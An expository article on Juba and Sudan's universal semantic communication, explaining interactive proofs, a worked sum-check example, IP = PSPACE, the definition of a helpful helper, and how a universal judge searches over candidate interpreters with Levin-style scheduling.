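# Can a weak verifier use a helpful prover it does not understand, and at what cost in running time?

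## A limited judge, a powerful helper and proofs the judge can check

Universal semantic communication is a problem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with little computing power wants answers from a far more powerful helper whose language it does not know. The question is whether the judge can still get correct answers using a single fixed strategy, and how much running time that would take. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan, computer scientists at MIT, posed the problem in 2007.

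An engineer could face a similar problem. Suppose she has designed a controller with 100 on-off switches and needs to know whether any setting of the switches triggers an alarm. There are $2^{100}$ settings, about $10^{30}$, which is too many for her laptop to check one by one. The laptop is connected to a supercomputer that we assume is powerful enough to answer the question. The supercomputer receives and returns strings of bits, but its manual is lost, so she does not know how to encode her question or which replies mean yes or no.

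There are gaps in power, trust and language between the laptop and the supercomputer. The laptop is too slow to do the work itself. The supercomputer may be faulty, or its owner may prefer a wrong answer, so a bare "no alarm" is weak evidence. The manual that would explain the supercomputer's language is missing. By 1990 complexity theorists had a good account of power and trust together in the theory of interactive proofs, but that theory assumes both parties use the same notation. Sudan (2009) writes in *Universal Semantic Communication* that in cryptography the "User does not trust Server, while here he does not understand her." Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, call the two settings duals, but the duality is a little loose because their judge still checks every answer, on the principle "Trust, but check."

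### What the judge can do alone

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each possible input. For example, the inputs might be alarm designs, and the question whether some switch setting triggers the alarm. An algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time if the number of steps on inputs of length $n$ grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains in this way what theorists mean by solving a problem "quickly". At $n = 100$, $n^2$ is ten thousand, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, the figure in the engineer's example.

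The judge may also toss coins. The problems it can solve without help form the class BPP, which contains the decision problems that a randomised computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. The one third is arbitrary, because a majority vote over 101 independent runs brings the error below one percent.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. The alarm question is in PSPACE because a program can try the settings one after another, reusing the same memory each time. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends within polynomially many moves is also in PSPACE, because a program can explore every line of play while storing only the current one. PSPACE also contains everything in BPP, since a program can run through all possible coin tosses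 in turn and count the outcomes.

Complexity theorists generally expect PSPACE to be much larger than BPP, but nobody has proved it. If the two were equal, the judge could do alone whatever a PSPACE-powerful helper could do for it. The strongest recent result in this direction is a computer-checked proof, released by Anthropic in November 2026, that the permanent of a matrix, a sum that looks like the determinant without its minus signs, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This does not separate BPP from PSPACE. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that ordinary programs may be far stronger than circuits that only add and multiply, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Any claim that a helper lets the judge do more therefore assumes that BPP and PSPACE differ.

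### Interactive proofs

The idea of a limited judge with a hard-working helper is older than the theory. Vidick and Watrous (2016), in *Quantum Proofs*, trace it to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 described an "absolute supervisor" whose assistant carries out a long search and must return with enough information for the supervisor to verify the result easily. This works well if the controller has an alarm setting, because the helper can name the setting and the laptop can try it. If there is none, the helper has nothing that short to show, only a list of $10^{30}$ harmless settings.

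In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, gave the supervisor two further resources, follow-up questions and coin tosses. The definition in Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, has a judge who runs in randomised polynomial time and a helper who may be any function at all from the conversation so far to the next reply. The pair forms an interactive proof for a decision problem if two conditions hold:

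- Completeness: when the claim is true, the honest helper gets the judge to accept with probability above 2/3.
- Soundness: when the claim is false, no helper, however clever or powerful, gets the judge to accept with probability above 1/3.

Repeating the exchange makes both errors as small as the judge likes. The judge needs the coins because, as Vidick and Watrous point out, a helper could otherwise work out every question in advance and hand over the finished transcript. The judge would then just be reading a written proof, as Edmonds's supervisor does.

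Graph non-isomorphism is the standard first example. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one yields the other. A star (one centre joined to three outer points) and a path (four points in a row) both have four points and three lines but are not isomorphic. For large graphs, the judge has no general polynomial-time test. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best proved bound, and its exponent still grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A helper can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming, but it is much less obvious how to prove that no renaming exists.

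*The Connes Embedding Problem* (Goldbring, 2021) describes the protocol. The judge secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, shuffles the names of its points at random, and sends the result to the helper, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful helper always answers correctly. It can tell the star from the path, for example, because only the star has a point with three lines. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either with equal probability. The message then carries no information about the coin, so even a helper with unlimited computing power guesses right only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce its chance of passing by luck to less than one in a million. The judge can run this test without comparing the two graphs, as long as the helper cannot see the coin.

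### A sum-check with numbers

That trick is special to graphs. The method that covers the alarm question, and a great deal else, is the sum-check protocol, in which a helper convinces the judge of the total of a very long sum. Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Take the polynomial

$$g(x,y) = x + xy + 2y,$$

with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The claim concerns the sum of $g$ over the four points where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true total is 7.

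The helper announces 7. The judge asks for $g(X,0) + g(X,1)$ as a polynomial in $X$, and an honest helper replies $3X + 2$. The judge adds its values at 0 and 1 and gets $2 + 5 = 7$, which matches the announced total. The judge must still test whether $3X + 2$ is the right polynomial, so it picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and computes $3 \cdot 10 + 2 = 32$. The claim about four terms is now a claim about two, that $g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 32$. The judge asks for $g(10,Y)$ as a polynomial in $Y$, and the helper sends $10 + 12Y$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 22, which add up to 32. The judge picks another random number, 5, and computes $10 + 12 \cdot 5 = 70$. It now has to verify only one value of $g$, which it can compute without help. Since $g(10,5) = 10 + 50 + 10 = 70$, the judge accepts.

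Suppose instead that the helper announces 8. The judge would reject the honest $3X + 2$, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so the helper has to send a different line whose values there add up to 8, such as $4X + 2$. The judge picks 10 and gets 42, where the true value is 32. The helper now has to support this second false total, so it sends, for example, $10 + 22Y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. The judge picks 5 and gets 120, which is 19 modulo 101. But $g(10,5)$ is 70, so the judge rejects.

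Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how one false statement forces the helper to make another about something smaller, until it has to misstate a value the judge can compute. The helper can avoid this only by luck. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false line gives the true value for at most one of the 101 numbers the judge might pick. A cheating helper therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of getting lucky in each of two rounds, and at most a 2 in 101 chance overall, just under 2 percent. Three independent runs bring that below one in a hundred thousand.

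The judge must pick its random number after the helper has sent its polynomial. If the helper knew beforehand that the judge would pick 10, it could send $88X + 61$. Modulo 101, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the false total 8, but its value at 10 is the true one, 32. The helper could then answer honestly from that point on, and the judge would accept the false total.

The judge could have added up four terms directly, so the protocol is useful only for larger sums. For $n$ variables the sum has $2^n$ terms, but the protocol has $n$ rounds and the judge evaluates $g$ at only one point. Lund and colleagues use the fact that two different polynomials of degree $r$ agree in at most $r$ places. If $g$ has degree at most $d$ in each variable and the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, the cheater's chance of success is therefore at most $nd/p$, and the judge can make $p$ very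 large with little extra computation. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the completeness and soundness of a generalised version.

### From sums to PSPACE

To turn the alarm question into a sum, we write the controller's design as a logical formula in 100 variables, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". We then replace "not $a$" by $1 - a$ and "$a$ and $b$" by the product $ab$, which is enough because "not" and "and" can express every other connective. The resulting polynomial equals 1 at each setting that triggers the alarm and 0 at every other setting. Its sum over all settings is the number of alarm settings, so the claim that no setting triggers the alarm becomes the claim that the sum is zero. If the formula has ten thousand symbols and we do the arithmetic modulo a prime above $2^{100}$,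 so that a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero, the laptop accepts a false "no alarm" claim with probability below $10^{-24}$. The laptop does about a hundred rounds of modest algebra and needs no list of harmless settings from the helper.

PSPACE takes one more idea, because a machine with limited memory may run for exponentially many steps, too many to write down. The machine gets from state $A$ to state $B$ in $2^k$ steps exactly when there exists a midpoint $M$ such that each half of the run, from $A$ to $M$ and from $M$ to $B$, takes $2^{k-1}$ steps. Applying this rule $k$ times gives a polynomial-length formula in which "there exists" and "for every" alternate. In arithmetic, "there exists" becomes the sum of the values at 0 and 1, "for every" becomes their product, and the whole formula is true exactly when the final number is not zero.

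Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomial, so after fifty of them the helper could have to send about $2^{50}$ coefficients. Adi Shamir kept the degree low by using dummy variables. Alexander Shen later did so more directly, with an operator that lowers the powers of a variable without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, where $x^2 = x$. The judge then runs a protocol much like the one above, removing one operation at a time.

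So every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse is easier to prove. Goldbring notes that a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations, one branch at a time, and compute the highest probability with which any helper could get the judge to accept. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, therefore equals PSPACE, so even a helper with unlimited computing power cannot help the judge decide problems outside PSPACE through an interactive proof.

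Hardly anyone had expected the class to be so large. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol for the permanent by e-mail on 13 December 1989, and Shamir then extended the result to all of PSPACE. Before that, Babai had thought it plausible that interactive proofs could not even handle claims of the "no alarm" kind. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had given formal evidence for this view by constructing an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions for free, relative to which some of these claims have no interactive proof. Their result does not rule out the new protocols, which need the question written as a formula that the judge can turn into a polynomial, because that method fails when an arbitrary oracle is added. Fortnow (2026) returns to this point in *Open No More*, which reports new oracle results about IP. In practice, the judge must be able to break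 down its own question, even though it need not see how the helper works.

### The missing language

All of this assumes that the judge and the helper share a notation. In the worked example, the helper sends the line $3X + 2$ as two numbers, 3 and 2, and the judge knows which is which. An honest helper that listed the coefficients in the opposite order would send 2 and 3. The judge would read $2X + 3$, find that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 instead of 7, and reject a true claim. The judge cannot tell such a misreading from a lie. A language gap therefore destroys completeness but not soundness. Soundness holds against every possible string of replies, so a misread reply is no more likely than a deliberate lie to get a false total accepted. Juba and Sudan's solution depends on this asymmetry.

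The judge lacks an interpreter, a program that translates its questions into a form the helper answers and turns the replies into answers the judge can use. The interpreter swaps two numbers in the case of the reversed coefficients, but it might have to reproduce a whole file format for the supercomputer. The judge has only black-box access to the helper, meaning it can send messages and read replies but cannot inspect or alter the helper's program. It therefore cannot derive the interpreter from that program, or distinguish between two helpers that have replied identically so far.

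A natural measure of an interpreter's size is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program for it in the judge's own programming language. An interpreter that puts a fixed header of 40 random-looking bits in front of every message has a description length of about 40 plus a constant, since the program has to contain the header. If the header is 40 zeros, the program needs only a short instruction to repeat a zero. Using a different programming language changes the description length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. There are $2^{40}$ possible headers of 40 bits, about a trillion, and the judge has no way to know which one to try first.

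Earlier theories had left this gap open. Claude Shannon's theory of communication deals with transmitting bits accurately, whatever they mean. In 1960 Hans Freudenthal designed Lincos, a language for radio messages to other worlds that was meant to build up from mathematics to simple stories, but he assumed a sufficiently "humanlike" recipient. Juba and Sudan's first draft, dated 12 February 2007 and marked "very preliminary", opens with an extraterrestrial named Alice who contacts a human named Bob by radio. The everyday counterpart is a computer connected to a new printer, where someone who knows both machines normally supplies a driver. The official report, *Universal Semantic Communication I* by Juba and Sudan (2007), followed on 4 September, and the conference version (2008) appeared in the proceedings of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

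Their draft also defines success for Bob, the judge, by what he wants from the conversation rather than by whether he translates Alice, the helper, correctly, because he has no way to detect some mistranslations. If Alice used "left" for "right", "clockwise" for "counter-clockwise", and so on for every word the swap affects, the two could converse sensibly forever without either noticing. In Juba and Sudan's basic case, Bob wants the answer to a decision problem that he cannot solve alone, and he succeeds if he gets that answer right, whatever Alice's words mean to her.

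## What makes an incomprehensible helper helpful

A judge can hope for correct answers only if the helper has them and some program could get them out. Juba and Sudan turned this into a definition. Let $L(x)$ be the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, to a decision problem $L$ on input $x$, and let $A_m$ be the helper $A$ as it behaves after an earlier conversation $m$. The helper is helpful for $L$ if

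$$\exists I\ \forall m\ \forall x:\quad \Pr\big[(A_m, I(x)) = L(x)\big] \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Here $I$ is an interpreter that runs in randomised polynomial time, and $(A_m, I(x))$ is the answer it outputs after talking to the helper about $x$. In words, a single efficient interpreter can use this helper to decide the problem on every input, whatever anyone said to the helper before.

The interpreter has to exist, but the judge does not need to know it. This condition cannot be weakened. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, point out that a judge that succeeds with every helper in a class is itself a working interpreter for each of them, so no judge can use a helper that no interpreter can use.

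The time limit matters because an interpreter with exponential time could answer the alarm question by brute force and ignore the helper, so every helper would count as helpful. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) extends the definition to other goals and other limits on computing power, but keeps the principle that the interpreter should have no more computing resources than the judge.

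A majority vote can again raise the success probability above 2/3, because the guarantee also holds after the interpreter's own previous runs.

Success on every input is a demanding requirement for a real machine. Juba and Sudan's 2007 draft also has a weaker requirement for problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that the judge can check. The interpreter translates the question, sends it and translates the reply into evidence, and this has to work for only a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the inputs of length $n$ that the judge is likely to meet, where $p$ is some polynomial. If $p(n) = n$, one success in a hundred is enough for inputs of length 100.

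### Silent, random and contrary helpers

A helper that never replies is not helpful for any problem outside BPP. If an interpreter could decide a problem with this helper, the judge could run the interpreter alone and fill in the empty replies itself, so the problem would be in BPP. The same argument applies to a helper that answers with coin tosses, because the judge can toss coins too. Both helpers count as helpful for problems inside BPP, where the interpreter can ignore them, but the judge does not need a helper for those problems.

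The definition does not require honesty. A helper that inverts every answer is as helpful as a truthful one, since the interpreter can swap yes and no. The helper also need not know anything about alarms. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, consider helpers that answer questions about a different decision problem from the judge's. The two problems are computationally equivalent, meaning an efficient program can rewrite questions about either one as questions about the other. The interpreter rewrites the judge's question, sends it to the helper and passes back the answer, so the engineer could settle her alarm question with a machine that only reports who wins a suitable board game.

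### Why earlier conversations matter

Juba and Sudan include the clause about earlier conversations because a helper might know every answer but mask it. Suppose the helper has drawn an endless list of secret random bits $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ in advance. In round $i$ it answers a question $y$ with $L(y) \oplus b_i$, which is the true answer if $b_i = 0$ and the opposite if $b_i = 1$. Anyone who knew $b_i$ could recover the answer at once, but the judge doesn't know it, so the replies look exactly like coin tosses to the judge.

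The masked helper does not count as helpful because the definition requires a single interpreter for all histories. A program that copies the next reply is wrong in about half of the rounds, and so is one that inverts it. The helper would pass if each history could have its own interpreter, because one of these two tiny programs works at any point. It would also pass if the definition covered only conversations with a fresh helper. For example, if $b_1 = 1$, the interpreter that asks one question and inverts the reply would always be right.

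A cleverer interpreter does no better. It could learn the mask on the first reply by asking a question whose answer it can work out, such as one about a controller with two switches, but the next mask is independent of that one, so this doesn't help it decode the next reply. Storing the first thousand masks in its program isn't enough either, because the definition also covers histories of more than a thousand rounds.

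The disguise works only because the masks have no pattern. If they alternated 0, 1, 0, 1, a single test question would reveal the helper's place in the sequence, and the interpreter could unmask every later reply. A helper that encrypts its replies with a fixed key also counts as helpful. Juba and Sudan describe one that uses a single public key for all its replies. An interpreter that contains the matching secret key can read them all, but this does not mean the judge could find that interpreter in a reasonable time.

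The clause also excludes a helper that one wrong message makes permanently useless. For example, a supercomputer might answer perfectly if the first message has the right format and otherwise cut the connection permanently. An engineer with the manual could use it, but it is not helpful under the definition because no interpreter can get anything out of it after a malformed first message.

This clause is strict, and Juba and Sudan acknowledge that it restricts the helper somewhat. They need it because a judge that doesn't understand the helper has to experiment. Every wrong interpreter it tries adds messages to the conversation, and the right one must still work afterwards. A password-protected helper, which stays silent unless a message begins with a certain string, satisfies the clause because wrong guesses have no lasting effect on it. A reset button would serve the same purpose. Goldreich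 and colleagues note that a reset prevents an incompatible conversation from harming later ones.

Later versions of the definition refer to the helper's internal states instead of its past conversations. In the 2011 version, the interpreter must succeed from every state of the helper. This requirement is formally slightly stronger, because a machine may have states that no conversation leads to. Goldreich and colleagues remark that the reachable states are enough for practical purposes.

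### What it means not to know the language

Helpfulness is a property of an individual helper, and each helper has a fixed language that could be built into some judge. To model a judge who doesn't know the helper's language, Juba and Sudan use a class of helpers and let the judge face any member of it.

The class has to be closed under translation. A dictionary here is an invertible function $f$ on messages such that efficient programs can compute both $f$ and its inverse. Juba and Sudan call a class semantically closed if, for every helper in it and every dictionary $f$, the class also contains a version of that helper that converses through $f$. The judge must send this version $f(m)$ where it would have sent the original helper $m$.

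An interpreter for the original helper is easy to adapt. Goldreich and colleagues apply $f$ to each outgoing message and the inverse of $f$ to each incoming one. The translated helper is then helpful too, as long as it recovers from messages that the dictionary cannot produce. It may reply to such messages with anything, even a well-formed falsehood. For example, if $f$ puts the bits 101 in front of every message, then a message that starts with 000 belongs to no language the helper uses.

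Juba and Sudan concede that this notion of a language is "somewhat broad". It treats any efficient scrambling of a natural message format as equally natural, although engineers do not do so when they choose formats. The broadest class contains every helpful helper, so a judge facing it can assume only that some interpreter exists. At the other extreme, an engineer who is sure that her supercomputer uses one of five known formats faces a class of five, so she knows a great deal about the language even before she identifies it.

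### Left, right and the limits of translation

Juba and Sudan do not require the judge to find the correct translation, the one that a third party fluent in both languages would supply. Their reason is an example in which two speakers use "left" and "right" with opposite meanings. If one says that the top of a wheel turning clockwise moves to the right, the other understands that the top of a wheel turning counter-clockwise moves to the left. Both statements are true, so neither speaker has any reason to suspect a mistake.

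Juba and Sudan conclude that a conversation must count as successful in the theory if the judge cannot distinguish it from a successful one. They do not treat all indistinguishable conversations as successful, since a judge also cannot tell one silent helper from another, and nobody would call conversations with silent helpers successful.

Sudan makes a similar point about two people who use different programming languages. He argues that if the receiver cannot tell which of two algorithms the sender means, both are equally useful to the receiver. This is true only if the receiver can observe everything he cares about. Goldreich and colleagues give an example where this condition fails, in which a computer must print a stream of bits on one of two printers. One prints each bit it receives and the other prints the opposite. Each printer is helpful, because a computer that knows which one it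 has can send the right bits. But without feedback, the computer cannot tell whether its pages are right, and no single strategy works with both printers. If the environment reports after each bit whether the printing was correct, the computer can handle either printer by starting as if it had the first and switching after the first failure.

The swap of left and right also goes unnoticed only while the words have no consequences outside the conversation. A traveller following directions to a station would soon discover it. A judge that gets only a yes or no to a decision problem is in the same position as the computer without feedback, because it cannot tell an inverted "no" from a true "yes". It needs a way to check the answer, which an interactive proof can provide.

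Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, connects the difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" where she would have said "rabbit", and tentatively adopts that translation. But "gavagai" could also mean a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and she cannot point at one of these without pointing at the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the general thesis that alternative translations always exist and nothing objective in the world decides between them. Juba infers that learning a partner's codebook is impossible in full generality, and that designers should aim for a particular effect instead.

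Quine's thesis is controversial. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. Juba and Sudan's theory does not need the thesis. In the example of left and right, there is a fact about what the helper means, and a bilingual third party could state it, but the judge lacks the evidence to determine it. Quine makes the much stronger claim that even complete evidence would leave the question open.

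### Do correct answers amount to understanding?

Goldreich and colleagues identify the meaning of a communication with the goal it achieves. They trace this view to John Dewey, who stated it in 1925, and to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who later described small "language games". In one, a builder calls out "slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. On this view, the assistant has understood if the slab arrives. Wittgenstein worked with examples, but Goldreich and colleagues wanted a definition precise enough to prove theorems about, so they added a third party to the model, a referee that watches the environment and decides whether the goal has been met.

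One objection is that the judge may get every answer right without learning what a single word means. Juba and Sudan agree, writing in their 2007 draft that success "does not (and should not)" show that the judge has learned the helper's language. In his slides, Sudan answers the question of whether it has with "Formally No!" and "Functionally Yes!", on the grounds that the judge could not otherwise solve such hard problems. That argument depends on BPP and PSPACE being different. If they were equal, the judge could solve the problems alone, and its success would be no evidence of communication.

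In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan defends the functional view with the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a foreign city. She never learns the many local words that don't come up, but this is no failure of communication if she reaches her destination. Juba accepts that linguists would call his subject pragmatics, the study of language in use, and that it sidesteps semantics in their sense, a precise assignment of meanings to symbols. But without knowing more about the system, he sees no grounds for assuming that such an assignment exists.

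The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the judge's goal. An engineer who wants to know whether her controller can trigger an alarm needs an interpreter that gets her the answer, and a theory of the supercomputer's vocabulary would add nothing. The same interpreter might be useless for asking why the alarm goes off or what else the supercomputer is computing. Functional understanding covers only the goal that the judge can test, and success at one goal does not guarantee success at another.

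### Known words, unmanageable arguments

A judge may also be unable to follow a helper because the message is too long, even if it knows the helper's language perfectly. The engineer could correctly read any line in a list of $10^{30}$ harmless switch settings written in her own notation, but she could never finish the list. The helper that sends two coefficients in reverse order writes a very short message, but the judge misreads it. People use "incomprehensible" for both situations, and when they cannot follow an AI's reasoning, it may not be obvious which one applies.

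An interpreter solves only the problem of an unknown language. If an argument is too much for the judge to take in, a faithful translation of it will be too. The judge then needs a way to check the argument without taking in all of it.

Juba gives the example of a judge with very little memory. The helper supplies a computation history, a record of every step a program took to reach its answer. The judge knows the format but cannot store the record. It can still pick steps at random and check that each one follows from the step before, which requires only a pointer into the record and a few details of the current step. If a fixed record of a million steps contains one illegal step, five million random checks have less than a one percent chance of missing it. This method saves the judge memory but no time, whereas the sum-check protocol saves time as well.

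## How the judge finds a working interpreter by trial and proof

Without the manual, the engineer cannot tell which interpreter is right by reading the supercomputer's replies. But she can list all the programs that might be the interpreter and try them in turn, as long as she can recognise success, which an interactive proof lets her do. If a candidate program gets the supercomputer to prove an answer to her, she can use the answer, whether or not the candidate translates its language correctly.

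Juba and Sudan turned this idea into a theorem about universal judges. A universal judge for a problem $L$ is a single randomised program that meets two conditions. With any helper that is helpful for $L$, it answers correctly with probability at least 2/3, in expected time polynomial in the input length. With any other helper, even a broken or hostile one, it gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, though it may need exponential time.

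They proved that a universal judge exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and an efficient program can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a question about that problem. Deciding who wins certain board games is a standard example. The alarm question is not known to be PSPACE-complete, but the engineer can rewrite it as a question about such a game.

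### Two readings of the same reply

In the earlier sum-check example, the true total was 7, and one helper sent its coefficients in reverse order. Suppose the judge considers two interpreters, one that leaves the coefficients as they are and one that swaps them, and two possible totals, 7 and 8. The judge then has four combinations to test.

The helper's first message is the pair 2, 3. With the swap, the judge reads $3X + 2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it rejects the total 8 at once. The true total, 7, passes this check and all later ones. Without the swap, the judge reads $2X + 3$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, so it rejects the true total.

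In the remaining combination, the wrong interpreter seems to support the false total 8. The judge picks a random number, say 10, and computes $2 \cdot 10 + 3 = 23$. The helper's next line is $10 + 12Y$, which the judge misreads as $12 + 10Y$. The misread line has values 12 and 22 at 0 and 1, which add up to 34 instead of 23, so the judge rejects. The judge accepts the false total only if it picks 100 in the first round and 1 in the second, which has probability 1 in 10,201.

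### The algorithm

In general, the judge has to guess three things: the interpreter, how much time it needs, and the answer to the original question. Given an input $x$ of length $n$, the judge in Juba and Sudan's proof does the following:

1. Start a slow exact algorithm for $L(x)$ in the background. If it finishes first, output its answer and stop.
2. Take the next combination of a program $I$, a time limit $t$ and an answer $b$ from a list that eventually reaches every combination.
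3. Play the judge's part in an interactive proof of the claim that $L(x) = b$.
4. Whenever the proof calls for a reply from the prover, rewrite the request as a question about $L$. Run $I$ with the helper on that question for at most $t$ steps, and use the result as the prover's reply.
5. Carry out $n + 18p(n)$ runs of this proof, where $2^{p(n)}$ is the maximum running time of the exact algorithm and $p$ is a polynomial.
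6. If a majority of the runs end in acceptance, output $b$ and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The exact algorithm in step 1 exists because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so brute force can solve any PSPACE problem in exponential time. The interactive proof in step 3 exists for both values of $b$ because a program that decides $L$ also decides the complement of $L$ once we invert its output.

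The judge includes the time limit because it cannot tell in general whether an unfinished program is about to answer or will run forever. A trial can fail because of the program, the answer or the time limit. The judge doesn't need to find out which, because it will return to the same program later with more time.

### Turning the prover's replies into questions

A helpful helper answers yes-or-no questions about $L$, but a proof may require more than yes-or-no answers. In the sum-check protocol, for example, the prover has to send polynomials. Step 4 works only if the judge can assemble the prover's replies from the helper's answers.

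This is easy if some setting triggers the alarm. The engineer asks whether any setting with the first switch on triggers it. If the answer is yes, she leaves the switch on, and otherwise she turns it off. Keeping the first switch as set, she asks the same about the second, and after 100 questions she has a complete setting that she can test. The helper's yes-or-no answers have given her a proof.

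Juba and Sudan do something similar for all of PSPACE, using an interactive proof in which the prover replies one bit at a time. Polynomial memory is enough to find the bit that gives the highest probability of acceptance, as in the argument that IP lies within PSPACE, so "Is the best next bit a 1?" is a question in PSPACE. Since $L$ is PSPACE-complete, an efficient program can rewrite it as a question about $L$, the kind the helper answers. In the sum-check example, each coefficient from 0 to 100 fits into seven bits, so the judge can obtain a line such as $3X + 2$ with fourteen questions.

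For a problem that is not PSPACE-complete, the prover's replies may be harder to compute than the answers, so a helper that can decide the problem may be unable to prove its answers.

The rewritten question contains the input, the claim and the messages so far, but not the judge's hidden coin tosses. Because the judge runs the candidate program on its own computer, it must also prevent the program from reading those tosses. Otherwise the program could send them to the helper, and a protocol such as the one for graph non-isomorphism would no longer be sound.

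Even the right interpreter may answer each question correctly with a probability of only 2/3, so a proof with many questions would almost certainly contain errors. In their 2011 paper, Juba and Sudan deal with this by having the judge ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions per question grows only with the logarithm of the length of the proof. With a thousand questions, asking each one 170 times keeps the chance of any wrong majority answer below 10 percent.

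In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan give a shorter proof of the theorem. Their candidates are programs that write the prover's messages themselves, and the judge checks the resulting transcript. The algorithm no longer has a rewriting step. Rewriting is needed only to prove that a working candidate exists, because the list includes a program that combines the interpreter with the rewriting.

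### Why a wrong candidate only wastes time

Soundness covers misread replies as well as lies, so a wrong interpreter is very unlikely to make the judge accept a false claim, even if the helper is hostile and knows the judge's list of candidate interpreters.

A wrong candidate also does no lasting harm if it sends the helper nonsense or runs out of time mid-conversation, because a helpful helper still works with the right interpreter afterwards.

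However, the judge may go through an enormous number of trials, so even a small chance of error in each one adds up. If false proofs passed one trial in a million, a judge that tried a billion wrong candidates would almost certainly accept one of them. The number of runs in step 5 prevents this. When the claim is false, each run ends in acceptance with probability at most 1/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a majority of $N$ runs end in acceptance is then at most $e^{-N/18}$. With $N = n + 18p(n)$, this equals $e^{-n/18} \cdot e^{-p(n)}$.

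The background algorithm limits the number of trials. It stops the whole search after at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps, and each trial takes at least one step, so there are fewer than $2^{p(n)}$ trials. The total probability of accepting a false claim is therefore at most

$$2^{p(n)} \cdot e^{-n/18} \cdot e^{-p(n)} = e^{-n/18} \left(\tfrac{2}{e}\right)^{p(n)}.$$

For example, if $n = 100$ and $p(n) = 100$, the judge does 1,900 runs per trial, and its total error is below one in a quadrillion.

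The background algorithm also ensures that the judge eventually stops if the helper is useless. The lecture slides *Semantic Communication* (2009) describe a "benign" view, on which all helpers are helpful and so this case doesn't matter, and a "paranoid" view, on which the judge should output either the right answer or a question mark. The algorithm meets a slightly different standard. It always gives an answer, which is almost always right, but it may take as long as brute force.

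### Levin's search schedule

The judge must still divide its time among the candidates. If it gave the first program unlimited time, it might never reach the second. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. The method divides its time among all programs and checks whatever they output. If any program finds solutions fast, the search takes longer by at most a constant factor, which depends on the program but not on the input. Juba and Sudan use interactive proofs as the check.

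The main schedule, which we can call the halving schedule, proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, the judge tries the first $i$ programs on the list and gives the $j$-th one a time limit of $2^{i-j}$ steps. In phase 4, for example, the limits are 8, 4, 2 and 1.

A run with limit $t$ takes up to $t^2$ steps, because the judge allows up to $t$ replies and up to $t$ steps for each. Running each candidate once in phase $i$ therefore takes about $4^i/3$ steps. Suppose the working interpreter is the $J$th candidate and needs a limit of $T$. It first gets this limit in phase $J + \log_2 T$, rounded up, and by then the judge has used on the order of $4^J T^2$ steps. For a given helper, $J$ is a constant. If $T$ grows as $n^k$, the total including the repeated runs is $O(n^{2k} p(n))$, which is polynomial.

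The right interpreter will occasionally fail its trial by chance. The judge then tries it again in the next phase. The probability of repeated failure falls much faster than the running time of the phases rises, so the expected running time remains polynomial.

But the constant $4^J$ is huge. If the list goes from short to long, an interpreter of $\ell$ bits comes after all $2^\ell - 1$ shorter programs. Its position $J$ is therefore at least $2^\ell$, so $4^J$ is at least $4^{2^\ell}$, which is doubly exponential in the interpreter's length.

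Juba and Sudan point out that a different schedule avoids this. In phase $i$, the $j$-th program now gets $i - j + 1$ steps, so the limits in phase 4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Phase $i$ costs $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + i^2$, or about $i^3/3$ steps, and all phases up to $i$ together cost about $i^4/12$. The interpreter in place $J$ gets $T$ steps in phase $J + T - 1$, so the judge finds it after about $(J+T)^4/12$ steps. Since $J$ is less than $2^{\ell+1}$, the total including the repeated runs is

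$$O\big(2^{4\ell}\, n^{4k}\, p(n)\big),$$

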